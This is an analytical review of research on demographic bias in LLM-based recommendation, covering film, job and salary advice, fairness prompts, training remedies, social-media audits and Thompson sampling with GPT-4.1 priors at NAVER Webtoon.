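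Sah, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *FairEval*, added personality to an audit of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but did not make that comparison. They take the equal-treatment view, under which a fair system should give similar lists with and without a reference to the user's identity. One of their illustrations shows the view's appeal. A user who asks for science fiction gets *Blade Runner 2049* and *The Matrix*, while a female professor from the Middle East who asks for the same thing gets *Lawrence of Arabia* and *The King's Speech*. This would be unjustified under any of the four views, because she had asked for science fiction.

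Their personality score measures how evenly different personalities affect the list. For each personality p, they compute sim(p), the similarity between its list and the neutral one, and then

PAFS = 1 − (average distance of sim(p) from its mean).

ChatGPT-4o scored at least 0.976 and Gemini at least 0.944, close to the perfect fairness score of 1. But the score can be 1 even when an introvert's and an extrovert's lists have no titles in common. For example, each list could share a different 12 of its 25 titles with the neutral list, and the score would be 1 because both are equally similar to it. The score also doesn't compare demographic groups, so it can't show whether personality explains the differences between them.

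The demographic results also call for caution. On one rank-based measure, several of Gemini's reported minimum scores for films are higher than the maximums, which is impossible. The Gemini gaps in list overlap for country, gender and age also match those in the same research group's 2026 paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

*PerFairX* compared neutral prompts with prompts that described a personality, using ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In every comparison, the measured gap between demographic groups was larger with the personality prompts. For films, it rose from 0.679 to 0.825 with ChatGPT and from 0.237 to 0.726 with DeepSeek, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sah concludes that personalization and fairness can conflict.

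The design can't support that conclusion. The study used only five user profiles per dataset, and some of the personality prompts also mentioned gender and age. One prompt requested films for "a young female user" who was agreeable, introverted and sensitive, and the resulting list included *The Notebook* and *Twilight*. Any of those words could have led to these choices. Sah also inferred users' personalities from the genres they liked, treating romance as a possible sign of agreeableness, so "agreeable" may mean little more than that the user watches romances.

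Even a convincing result would not settle the fairness question, because explaining a group trend doesn't make it a better guide to any one person's taste. Suppose agreeable people prefer romance, everyone else prefers action, and 60 percent of women but only 40 percent of men are agreeable. Personality would then explain the entire gender gap in film preferences. But a service that had only a new user's gender and recommended romance to women would still be wrong about the 40 percent of women who aren't agreeable.

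### Jobs, pay and persuasion

Job advice can affect someone's income for years, so a bad recommendation matters more there than it does for films. Salinas and colleagues tested two models from early 2023, GPT-3.5 (then the model behind ChatGPT) and Meta's LLaMA. They asked each model to suggest jobs for a friend in the United States who had just been laid off and might have to return to a particular country. They varied the country and the friend's pronoun, and gave no information about the friend's skills.

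In all three versions of the prompt, ChatGPT suggested software and engineering jobs in fewer than 15 percent of its answers for Mexicans. For every other nationality, it did so in more than 90 percent of its answers in two of the three versions. The median salary of the suggested jobs was about $30,000 for Mexicans and between $85,000 and $106,000 for the other nationalities. LLaMA's suggestions for Mexicans were also the lowest-paid, but by a smaller margin.

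When the prompt named no country, however, the median salary in ChatGPT's answers was only $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women, so mentioning most countries raised the salary sharply and mentioning Mexico did not. Perhaps ChatGPT assumed that someone who might have to return to Germany or India was a skilled worker on a visa, but that a Mexican in the same position was a laborer. That would still be a stereotype, but it would have worked by denying Mexicans a favorable assumption that ChatGPT made about other foreigners.

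Gender affected the type of job more than the salary. Both models suggested administrative and assistant roles more often for women and trades such as plumbing more often for men, and ChatGPT's split often matched US labor statistics. On the evidence view, that match doesn't justify the split, because the statistics show who does these jobs now and the prompts contained nothing about the friend's abilities.

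Newer models still give men and women different career advice. Born and colleagues sent 86,000 requests for help with salary negotiations, in which the candidates' qualifications and circumstances were the same and only the signs of gender differed. In the larger of their two experiments, first names and pronouns were the only such signs. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men:

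- Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915.
- The average across all four models, which also included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, was $5,820. Born and colleagues advise against relying on it because the models differed so much.

The models also ranked 25 items a candidate could negotiate. The odds that a model ranked remote work higher for women than for men were 2.32 to 1, and the odds for parental leave were 2.26 to 1. Stock options and help with relocation ranked higher for men. These differences closely followed the ratings of 500 American adults, who had judged how strongly each item suggested a caregiver or a breadwinner. The prompts did not mention children or family plans.

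Born and colleagues consider the objection that the models could be accurate, since women may value flexibility more on average. They reply that applying an average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is discrimination even if the average is right. They also cite research in which the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when people were reminded of the long-term cost in pay. Advice that puts those terms first without mentioning the cost could therefore help create the preference it seems to be based on.

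The objection is even weaker for the salary targets. Some women do want flexible hours, but a lower salary target doesn't seem to serve anyone's preferences. At best, the model is predicting that employers will pay women less, and a candidate who adopts that prediction as her target helps make it come true. So the evidence view can partly justify the advice about parental leave, but it gives no good reason for setting women's salary targets lower.

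If a woman asked for and received $1,594 less, then got raises of 3 percent a year, she would lose about $18,000 over ten years. With the largest gap, she would lose about $182,000. But the experiments measured only differences in advice. No real candidate took part, so nobody knows how many women would follow the advice or what employers would offer. Born and colleagues point to decades of research showing that people's expectations influence how they negotiate, which makes harm plausible.

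With targeted messages, it is also unclear whose request counts. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) prompted three models to write climate messages for a specified gender and age group, some in favor of clean energy and some in favor of fossil fuels. The sender wanted the messages tailored, but the intended readers had no say. The request view protects users who make their own choices but offers little guidance when an advertiser chooses for them.

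Islam scored 1,320 messages for persuasive style by adding up measures of active verbs, confident words such as "will" instead of "might", and direct commands. GPT-4o's messages averaged 0.56 for men and 0.33 for women, and Llama 3.3's averaged 0.12 and −0.01. Mistral's gap was too small to distinguish from chance. All three models used more confident language for men, which was the most consistent difference. Commands were, if anything, more common in messages for women.

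The evidence for age is weaker. Words associated with warmth, such as "kind" and "caring", were heavily overrepresented in messages for people over 65, but that comparison used only four messages per age group from each model. Islam also concludes that adding a region and a theme to the prompt made the differences larger. This conclusion is unsupported for persuasive style, because Islam did not score the messages from the simpler prompts. No one tested the messages on readers either, and some people may find a cautious "might" more convincing than a confident "will".

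## Does it help to remove the attributes or ask the model to be fair?

The simplest remedy is to leave age, gender and location out of the prompt. Two new users who differ only in gender then get the same recommendations, apart from random variation. But this works fully only if the prompt contains nothing else about the person. Many prompts also include a name, a message the user wrote, a recording of their voice or a list of films they watched, and each of these can be a proxy for the missing attributes.

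The more accurately a model can infer gender from a proxy, the more of the old difference the proxy restores. In the test by Andre and colleagues, 32 percent of the films for "a male" were action films, compared with 18 percent for "a female". Suppose a model without the gender field guesses gender correctly for 80 percent of men and 80 percent of women, and treats the guess as fact. Men then get 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 18 = 29.2 percent action films and women get 20.8 percent. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 8.4, and one person in five gets the list meant for the other gender. In general, if the model guesses with accuracy a for both genders, a share 2a − 1 of the gap remains, which is zero only if the guesses are no better than chance.

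### What a name, a text or a voice gives away

Names are an easy proxy for gender. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), three models guessed gender about as accurately for suspended accounts as for active ones, which suggests they relied mainly on user names. A service can delete names from its prompts with little loss.

Gender cues are harder to remove from writing. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) took 8,992 letters recommending applicants to an American medical training program, replaced the applicants' names with placeholders, and changed all the male words to female ones, such as "he" to "she". They then trained three language models to guess each applicant's gender from the edited letters. Words such as "emotional" and "humanitarian" pointed to women,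 and deleting the most telling words lowered accuracy by at most 5.5 percent. But even before those deletions, the best model was right only 68 percent of the time. Always answering "man" would have been slightly more accurate, because 69 percent of the letters were about men. Alexander and colleagues still describe the predictions as better than chance, and they emphasize a score that gives both genders equal weight.

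Models also react differently to different cues for the same group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* used 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to measure how names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels changed the answers of three models, including GPT-5.2. Two kinds of cue for the same race, such as a name and a dialect, changed the answers in only moderately similar ways (average correlation 0.66), while the same kind of cue for two different races changed them almost identically (0.98). Much of a model's reaction to a name therefore seems to come from the presence of a name, whichever group it suggests. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues made the answers more favorable to Black users and others made them less favorable. A company that finds no bias when it tests its system with names still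 can't assume that dialect causes none.

According to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), models show less bias when a prompt states a person's group than when a name or a writing sample implies it. If so, deleting only the stated group leaves in the prompt the cues that produce more bias.

The evidence on voices suggests the opposite. For BASIS-Bench, a speech benchmark, Ambilduke and colleagues had eight speech models choose between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations of what a speaker said. The models received a transcript, the voice, or the voice with the speaker's age or gender stated in text. The table shows how the share of stereotypical choices changed, in percentage points.

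| Speaker | Voice instead of transcript | Label added to the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly | +4.0 | +20.1 |
| Young | −3.2 | +9.2 |
| Female | +2.1 | +4.7 |
| Male | −1.4 | +3.4 |

For these models, leaving out the label avoids most of the stereotyping, especially of older people, partly because some models can't reliably tell age from a voice. Voxtral recognized only 13 percent of the elderly speakers and made stereotypical choices for them 49 percent of the time, close to an even split. That rose to 76 percent when the prompt stated their age. Qwen3-Omni recognized 88 percent of the elderly speakers, but its choices for them were stereotypical only 53 percent of the time without the label, compared with 85 percent with it. Leaving out the label could work less well for a later model that connects voices to stereotypes more readily.

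BASIS-Bench used synthetic voices, and most of its tasks were not recommendations. One task did have models choose between "men's" and "women's" versions of the same product based only on the speaker's voice. They chose the version that matched the speaker's gender for 66 percent of female speakers but only 51 percent of male speakers, which is about chance, although they could usually identify a speaker's gender when asked.

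### Past choices

Even without names and voices, a recommender can hardly work without the interaction history, which can reveal a user's gender. In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to predict the gender of MovieLens users from their ratings. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, correctly identified 79 percent of the men and 81 percent of the women. Always guessing "man" would have been right for 72 percent of users, but for none of the women.

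A list based on a person's history can still follow from their own choices, so it is not always stereotyped. The guess does harm when a system applies it to something unrelated to that history, for example when it uses the films someone has watched to decide which jobs or cosmetics to show them.

It can also do harm when the person's tastes are unusual for their gender. Roy and colleagues surveyed 630 people to find out which genres men and women prefer, then compared the results with users' ratings. They report that 74.5 percent of MovieLens users fit the stereotype for their gender. But 72 percent of the users were men, so 72 percent would have fit even if every user, male or female, had rated more films from the "male" genres than from the "female" ones. The combined figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the stereotype describes women.

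### Telling the model to be fair

Removing the attributes leaves their proxies in place, so a designer might add an instruction not to act on them. The sentence Das and Sakib added to their prompts narrowed most gaps, but those prompts stated the attributes explicitly. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested fairness instructions in prompts that gave indirect cues to the attributes.

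They used real histories of 300 news readers and 300 job seekers. Each prompt listed ten articles or jobs from a person's history and requested five new titles for "this user". In other versions, Rotar and colleagues replaced "this user" with "him", "her" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". They ran the prompts on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with no instruction or with one of three:

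- The role instruction tells the model that it is an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes.
- The reflection instruction tells it to consider biases that "inferred or stated user characteristics" could introduce, and to be fair to every group.
- The named-attribute instruction is the same, except that it names the attribute to be fair about, such as gender.

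The table shows FaiRLLM's fairness score for jobs, the gap between groups in similarity to the neutral list, so lower is fairer.

| Model | Cue | No instruction | Role | Reflection | Named attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Age | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Llama | Age | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Mistral | Age | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Gemma | Gender | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
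| Llama | Gender | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Mistral | Gender | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |

The instructions narrowed the age gap in eight of nine cases. The best result came from Llama with the reflection instruction, which reduced the standard deviation between age groups by 74 percent, from 0.208 to 0.054, when only exact title matches counted. The reduction was 50 percent on a measure that also gives credit for similar meanings.

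For gender, the instructions widened the gap in seven of nine cases, and with Gemma it nearly tripled. The gender gaps had been small, so there was little room to improve. Perhaps an instruction about bias causes a pronoun to affect recommendations when it otherwise wouldn't, but this doesn't explain why naming gender helped with Llama and Mistral. A company that uses such an instruction has to test it on its own model and task, separately for each attribute.

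Some of the age difference may also have been reasonable, because the roles convey more than age. A college student may need part-time work, and a job seeker with young children may prefer to avoid night shifts. Yet with ten past jobs already in the prompt, the roles and pronouns did not help the models predict which jobs people went on to look at or apply for. They changed the accuracy score by between −0.078 and +0.003 compared with the neutral prompt.

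For news, the age score was close to zero with every model and instruction, but only because the lists for all the age roles shared almost no titles with the neutral list and so were about equally far from it.

The instructions usually had little effect on accuracy, except with Llama. The role instruction made Llama's recommendations less accurate on both tasks, and the reflection instruction, which had worked well for jobs, made them less accurate for news.

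### Retraining the associations

An instruction doesn't change the model's associations. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to counteract them through training in *Investigating and Mitigating Stereotype-aware Unfairness in LLM-based Recommendations*. They argue that conventional recommenders avoid this problem because they learn a separate vector for each user and item. A language model represents users and items in the same vocabulary, so an association between the words "female" and "dress" can become an association between a customer and a product.

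To measure this, they first work out which items are typical of a group. If 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men have watched a film, it leans toward women by 0.2. Only items that lean much further than average, by two or three standard deviations, count as stereotyped. For one group, the score is then

1 − (share of such items in users' histories) / (share of such items in their recommendations),

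and the published figure averages this over the groups. It is zero if the recommendations match the histories. If items typical of women make up 70 percent of women's histories and 95 percent of their recommendations, it is 1 − 0.70/0.95 = 0.26. This is Steck's idea of calibration, applied to stereotyped items instead of genres.

Zhao and colleagues trained T5, a small, older language model, to predict whether a person would like a given film or book. They tested gender on the MovieLens dataset and age (teenagers versus adults) on BookCrossing. Removing the user's profile from the prompt barely helped. The score fell from 0.792 to 0.752 on MovieLens and from 0.624 to 0.591 on BookCrossing, so most of the distortion remained when the prompt contained only titles. Training on users' ratings had made the distortion worse, raising the MovieLens score without a profile from 0.604 to 0.752. The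 stereotype therefore did not come only from the text the model had originally learned from.

Their remedy, Mixture-of-Stereotypes, adds small trainable parts to a language model that itself stays unchanged:

1. For each training prompt, the system writes extra versions that mention a group, such as "a female user", to bring out the model's associations.
2. A small network called a router learns which of four modules, the "experts", should handle each version.
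3. Another layer gives each expert a weight. Together the weighted experts produce a soft prompt, a series of learned vectors that works like extra words in front of the real prompt.
4. Training adjusts all these parts to predict people's likes correctly, bring the stereotype score closer to zero and keep the experts different from one another.

The finished system does not need the user's profile. The next table compares it with training the whole model, either for accuracy alone or with the stereotype score as a second goal. Precision is the share of recommended items that people liked, and recall is the share of liked items that the system recommended. The stereotype scores are for prompts without a profile.

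| Data | Method | Stereotype score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Accuracy only | 0.752 | 0.758 | 0.696 |
| MovieLens | Both goals | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| MovieLens | Mixture-of-Stereotypes | 0.555 | 0.778 | 0.508 |
| BookCrossing | Accuracy only | 0.591 | 0.806 | 0.641 |
| BookCrossing | Both goals | 0.561 | 0.843 | 0.681 |
| BookCrossing | Mixture-of-Stereotypes | 0.557 | 0.794 | 0.730 |

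On MovieLens, the method reduced the stereotype score by about a quarter, but the system then recommended only half of the films people liked, down from 70 percent. On BookCrossing, it recommended more of the books people liked, but the stereotype score was almost the same as with the simpler approach of adding a second goal. Even a score of 0.555 is far from calibrated, because for a single group it would mean that stereotyped items were more than twice as common in the recommendations as in the histories.

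Zhao and colleagues also report that their method is fairer than three existing ones. The comparison favors their method because they trained it to lower the same score they used to judge fairness, while each of the others targets a different measure of fairness.

Ma and colleagues describe two other remedies that involve training. One alters users' histories before training to balance the kinds of items in them, and the other assigns a separate module to each sensitive attribute. Rotar and colleagues point out that methods that change a model require access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that rents a closed model from another firm usually can't use these methods and has to rely on prompts and reranking.

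### Bias without any labels: two audits of social media posts

Two audits from 2026 measured which authors gain visibility when a language model selects posts without being told who wrote them. The audits did not personalize the selection or examine the users who receive the recommendations, but they show how a system can treat groups differently without any demographic field.

For the earlier audit, *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly choose 10 posts out of 100 from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit, based only on the text. On Twitter/X, the only platform where the researchers could estimate authors' characteristics, posts by left-leaning authors were overrepresented by about 9 percentage points. Differences by gender were small and varied by model. In a statistical model of the choices, polarization, topic and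 toxicity mattered most, and the author's demographics had almost no importance of their own. The researchers conclude that the skew would persist even if a platform masked all demographic signals.

That audit is weaker because it relied on demographics that other language models had inferred, partly from the same kind of text. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their age, gender and seven other attributes in a survey. Given only the text, the recommender models overrepresented authors aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points and underrepresented those aged 25 to 34 by 2.7 points.

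Topic is a likely reason, because all three models strongly favored posts about news and social issues, which made up 49 percent of the posts by people over 65 but only 15 percent of those by people aged 18 to 24. A model that favors news will favor older authors even if it doesn't use their age. But controlling for topic, length, tone and the other measured features shrank the typical demographic association by only about a third, and most associations remained statistically significant.

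Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the differences, although older authors lost some of their advantage. Adding labels for the authors' actual demographics after that changed little, which suggests that removing the labels from such a system would leave most of the skew in place. It doesn't prove that the labels are harmless, because the models already had the text and the popularity data when they received them.

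The wording of the task made a larger difference. When the models were told to pick controversial posts, the age skew reached 11.5 points in favor of older authors, and when they were told to pick popular ones, it reversed slightly. No wording removed the skew for every group. Both audits express doubt that prompts can solve the problem, but they varied only the goal of the selection and never told the models to be fair. Their results therefore don't contradict Rotar and colleagues' finding that such instructions partly worked.

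### What the remedies cost

Deleting location does more harm than deleting age or gender, because location and language often determine whether an item is of any use. A user without a location also gets the model's default recommendations, which were overwhelmingly Western in the test by Andre and colleagues. A new Japanese user whose country the service deletes would therefore lose most of the films from outside the West. Some of these users may prefer the more Western list, but nobody asked them which they preferred.

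A service can avoid part of this loss by applying location and language as fixed rules outside the model. It can remove films without Italian audio or subtitles before the model ranks the rest, or send flood warnings by postcode. An age limit on violent films can work the same way. The model then never receives the attribute, although it may still infer it from the remaining candidates, since a catalog full of Italian titles suggests an Italian user.

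Fairness instructions can make a model overcorrect. In Rotar and colleagues' news test, prompts that contained "her" and named gender as the bias to avoid produced a disproportionate number of headlines with female words. There were more stories about women's sports and women's achievements, while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. A woman whose ten past articles were about the stock market might then be shown women's football because of a pronoun, a recommendation still based on her gender instead of her reading. The reflection instruction, which did not name gender, gave the most even balance of male and female words.

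Deleting an attribute can also hide the bias that remains. If a service withholds gender from the model but keeps it in a separate, protected record, it can still compare the lists that women and men receive. If it deletes gender everywhere, proxies for gender still affect the recommendations, but the service can no longer make that comparison.

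## Can exploration correct a stereotyped first guess?

A service can also let a language model guess what a group will like and rely on clicks to correct the guess. This requires exploration, which means showing users some items that the model expects them to dislike. Without exploration, a feedback loop can confirm almost any starting assumption. The opposite is exploitation, which means showing the items with the best current estimates.

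### How Thompson sampling decides what to try

Statisticians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who can learn which slot machine pays best only by playing. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a system has tried one option 1,000 times with 600 successes, a second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third five times with two successes. The second and third have about the same estimated success rate, but the estimate for the third is far less certain.

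A greedy system, which always chooses the option with the highest estimate, would keep choosing the first and probably never reveal whether the third is better. A system that sometimes chose at random would reveal this, but it would try the second option as often as the third, even though 1,000 attempts have practically ruled the second out.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids both problems. It keeps a probability distribution of plausible success rates for each option. To choose, it draws one random value from each distribution and takes the option with the highest value. In the example, it chooses the first option about 82 percent of the time, the third 18 percent and the second almost never.

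A beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), is a convenient choice for clicks. Its mean is α/(α + β). Each click adds 1 to α, and each view without a click adds 1 to β. A new item can start at Beta(1, 1), which makes every click rate equally likely. A designer can also start with larger numbers, which has the same effect as adding imaginary views. Russo and colleagues suggest basing these numbers on the past click rates of similar items.

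Thompson sampling therefore explores an option only while its estimate is uncertain. It stops choosing an option once plenty of evidence supports a low estimate, and it treats 1,000 attempts made up by a language model the same way as 1,000 real ones.

### GPT-4.1's guesses at NAVER Webtoon

NAVER Webtoon, a South Korean platform for online comics, tested such a system on live traffic from March 7 to April 3, 2026. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, 2026) describes a new feature that shows users other readers' comments to interest them in a comic. A separate recommender first picks 50 comics for each user, and Thompson sampling then picks 10 comments about them. It keeps separate estimates for eight user segments, one for each combination of two genders and four age groups.

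New comments have no clicks, so GPT-4.1 supplied the priors. It gave each comment a base score b, between 0 and 1, for its general appeal to first-time readers, and an adjustment Δ for each gender, between −0.35 and 0.40. The prior mean for a segment is

μ = b + 2Δ,

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where Δ is the adjustment for that segment's gender. The comment then starts at Beta(α₀, β₀), with

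α₀ = 1 + round(40μ) and β₀ = 1 + round(40(1 − μ)).

The prior strength of 40 gives the model's guess the weight of 40 views. Lee and Kang chose 40 so that the priors would have a visible effect in a test with little traffic, and they set the gender weight of 2 by judgment. Every hour, the system adds the segment's clicks and unclicked views from the past seven days to the starting numbers.

In an invented example, a comment has a base score of 0.20, with adjustments of +0.10 for men and −0.10 for women. The prior mean is 0.20 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.40 for men and 0.20 − 2 × 0.10 = 0 for women, so the comment starts at Beta(17, 25) in a male segment and Beta(1, 41) in a female one. The table shows how the estimated click rates change after 12 views in each segment.

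| Response | Estimate for men | Estimate for women |
|---|---|---|
| No views yet | 17/42 = 40.5% | 1/42 = 2.4% |
| 12 views each, no clicks | 17/54 = 31.5% | 1/54 = 1.9% |
| 12 views each, 2 clicks each | 19/54 = 35.2% | 3/54 = 5.6% |
| 12 views each, 12 clicks from women, none from men | 17/54 = 31.5% | 13/54 = 24.1% |

After 12 views without a click, men and women have responded identically, yet the men's estimate is still 17 times the women's. The ratio stays at 17 no matter how many times both groups ignore the comment, and only clicks can reduce it. Even if every woman and no man had clicked in those 12 views, the men's estimate would still be higher.

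Few women would see the example comment and have the chance to click on it anyway. An ordinary comment with the same base score and no gender adjustment starts at Beta(9, 33). If the system draws one value from each comment's distribution, the example comment beats the ordinary one 97 percent of the time for men, but only about once in 840 times for women. To appear on a woman's screen, it would have to rank in the top 10 among all the comments on 50 comics, and the typical comic had 16 comments.

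Overestimates are therefore easier to correct than underestimates. If an estimate is too high, the system shows the comment often, users ignore it, and the estimate falls. If it is too low, the system doesn't collect the clicks that could raise it. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in hiring, which it calls "perpetual underestimation". Even unprejudiced employers who underrate a minority group early on rarely hire from it, so they don't learn that they were wrong.

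The seven-day window makes early guesses even harder to correct, because old clicks and views drop out of the calculation while the prior stays at full strength. If 12 men a week saw the example comment and none ever clicked, its estimate would still be 31.5 percent a year later. The median comment had 12 views in seven days across all segments, an average of 1.5 per segment. So for most comments, GPT-4.1's scores remained the main influence on the estimate.

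Gender is a strong signal in Lee and Kang's formula, although they describe it as a weak one. They told GPT-4.1 to give typical comments base scores between 0.10 and 0.30 and ordinary gender penalties between −0.05 and −0.20. After doubling, many of those penalties cancel the whole base score. The scores were also far too high as estimates of click rates, since users clicked on fewer than 2 percent of the comments they saw. In the example, the estimate of 2.4 percent for women is therefore the more realistic one, but the comment still ranks below others with inflated estimates.

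### What the live test found

About 595,000 users saw each of three versions. The control version started every comment at Beta(1, 1), and the Gender Prior used the formulas above. The Content Prior replaced the gender adjustment with a bonus for comments that express what is distinctive about a comic, so its starting estimates were the same for every segment. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

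| Version | Views that led to a click | Clicks that led to reading | Readers per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.819% | 41.1% | 748 |
| Gender Prior | 1.846% | 41.6% | 768 |
| Content Prior | 1.716% | 41.7% | 715 |

The Gender Prior raised the click rate by 1.48 percent, or 27 clicks per 100,000 views, which is not statistically significant. The click rate rose by 9.51 percent for comments with 10 to 49 earlier views, 6.72 percent for those with 50 to 199, and 3.07 percent for those with 200 or more. Comments with fewer than 10 views showed no significant gain, so the priors seem to have helped most once a few real responses had come in.

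Gender may not explain most of that early benefit. The Content Prior, which ignores gender when it sets starting estimates, gained 7.76 percent for comments with 10 to 49 views. The comments being compared may also differ between versions, because each version chose which ones to show. A comment that reached 30 views under the Gender Prior is probably one that GPT-4.1 rated highly, while under the control version it could be almost any comment.

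The Gender Prior raised clicks by 13.76 percent among males aged 17 or under, but it had no significant effect in any female segment, where changes ranged from −5.2 to +0.8 percent. This is puzzling because comments with higher female scores did tend to get more clicks in the control version, so GPT-4.1's ideas about what appeals to women had some basis.

The test can't isolate the effect of the gender adjustment because no version used the base score alone. Lee and Kang also acknowledge that they did not compare separate updating for each segment with pooled updating, in which everyone's clicks count for every segment. Suppose men view the example comment 100 times and click on it five times, while no woman sees it. The women's estimate stays at 2.4 percent with separate updating but rises to 6/142, or 4.2 percent, with pooled updating. Pooling could therefore correct a wrong guess about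 gender, but it would also pull women's recommendations toward men's tastes wherever men supply most of the clicks.

Both versions with LLM priors showed fewer distinct comments than the control version and concentrated views on a smaller set. The priors thus reduced exploration, but the control version was extreme because its Beta(1, 1) prior has a mean of 50 percent, while the real average is about 2 percent. It therefore treated every new comment as excellent until several users had ignored it. A control version that started comments near the real average would have been a harder test for GPT-4.1.

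Lee and Kang's results suggest that a model's guesses can speed up the search for popular comments. However, they do not report how often a comment with a low starting estimate for one gender later recovered, so it is unclear whether clicks corrected the wrong guesses.

### How wrong can the first guess be?

Random errors in a prior do less damage than errors that all point the same way. In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models answer surveys in place of real people, for example by choosing between two COVID-19 vaccines. They trained a bandit algorithm on these answers, then had it predict real respondents' choices with their demographics as input. With 10,000 answers from GPT-4o, it made 11.5 percent fewer wrong choices than the same algorithm without that training.

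The researchers then corrupted the invented answers. Replacing some with random ones shrank the advantage but never made the algorithm clearly worse than starting from nothing. Reversing them was more harmful. The advantage remained when 30 percent of the answers were reversed, almost disappeared at 40 percent and became a disadvantage from 50 percent onward. With 70 percent reversed, 1,000 invented answers increased wrong choices by 7.9 percent and 10,000 increased them by 32.4 percent, because real responses take longer to outweigh more false evidence.

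A stereotype is wrong in the same direction every time for people who don't fit it, so for them it resembles the reversed answers more than the random ones. A model can also do harm without deliberate corruption. On a survey about holiday destinations, Qwen 3's original answers increased wrong choices by about 2 percent. Bayley and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a biased prior discriminates from its first day, before feedback can correct it.

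The losses can be large if the prior nearly rules out the truth. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) reports that when the prior gives the truth a small probability p, losses grow in proportion to √(1/p), so reducing p from 4 percent to 1 percent doubles them. According to earlier work cited in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the average loss per decision may never approach zero in the worst cases.

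Letting the language model do the exploring is no safer. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models repeatedly chose among three options with fixed payoffs, a problem that a standard algorithm solves within a few turns. Changing only the names of the options turned nearly perfect choices into nearly the worst possible ones.

Exploration can work much better if the algorithm gives a bonus to people whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this on past applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large company. The company's recruiters had given 9.4 percent of interviews to Black or Hispanic applicants. An algorithm that chose the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired would have reduced that share to 4.2 percent. An algorithm that added the uncertainty bonus would have raised the share to 24.3 percent.

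Li and colleagues estimate that the company would have hired 27 percent of the applicants chosen with the bonus and 32 percent of those chosen without it, compared with 10 percent of those its recruiters chose. Exploration therefore lowered the hiring rate, but both algorithms did far better than the recruiters. These are estimates from historical records, since the company used neither algorithm to select applicants and nobody knows how people it never interviewed would have done.

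The bonus helped Black and Hispanic applicants because the company had little data on them and the algorithm treated its predictions as uncertain. NAVER's formula gives every guess the same strength of 40, however little information GPT-4.1 had. With a strength of 4, the example comment would start at Beta(1, 5) for women and an ordinary comment at Beta(2, 4), so the example comment would win 22 percent of the draws instead of one in 840. A weak prior is easier to correct, but it also shows users more unpromising comments at the start.

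### Google's exploratory interests

A language model can also propose new topics to explore instead of predicting which existing items a group will like. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, developed at Google for a short-video platform with billions of users. The researchers sorted the platform's videos into 761 clusters by topic and trained Gemini to name a new cluster for someone who had watched videos from two others. In their example, the model suggests sharks and other sea life to a viewer of videos about buses and tropical fruit. There are only 761 × 761 = 579,121 pairs of clusters, so the researchers could compute every answer in advance. A conventional recommender then chose videos from the new cluster.

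In live tests, this system showed users more unfamiliar topics than any existing recommender it was compared with. Users responded about as positively as they did to recommenders that stick to known interests.

In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed clusters with free text. A small version of Gemini receives titles from a user's viewing history, grouped by similarity. It describes the interest behind each group and adds three related but new interests. For each request, the system randomly picks one existing and one new interest, finds matching videos and passes them to the platform's usual ranking model.

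During the live test of more than 30 days, videos from the new interests received 40.91 percent fewer impressions than videos from existing ones, but users were 13.6 percent more likely to watch them when shown. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the new interests uncover topics that a traditional recommender misses.

The ranking model may explain part of the 13.6 percent, because it probably showed only the most promising videos from the new interests, and those it held back might have done worse. Together, the two figures imply that the new interests still produced about a third fewer watched videos (0.591 × 1.136 = 0.67). The whole system, including the existing interests, raised total watch time by 0.04 percent, a small but statistically significant gain that came mostly from people who use the platform less.

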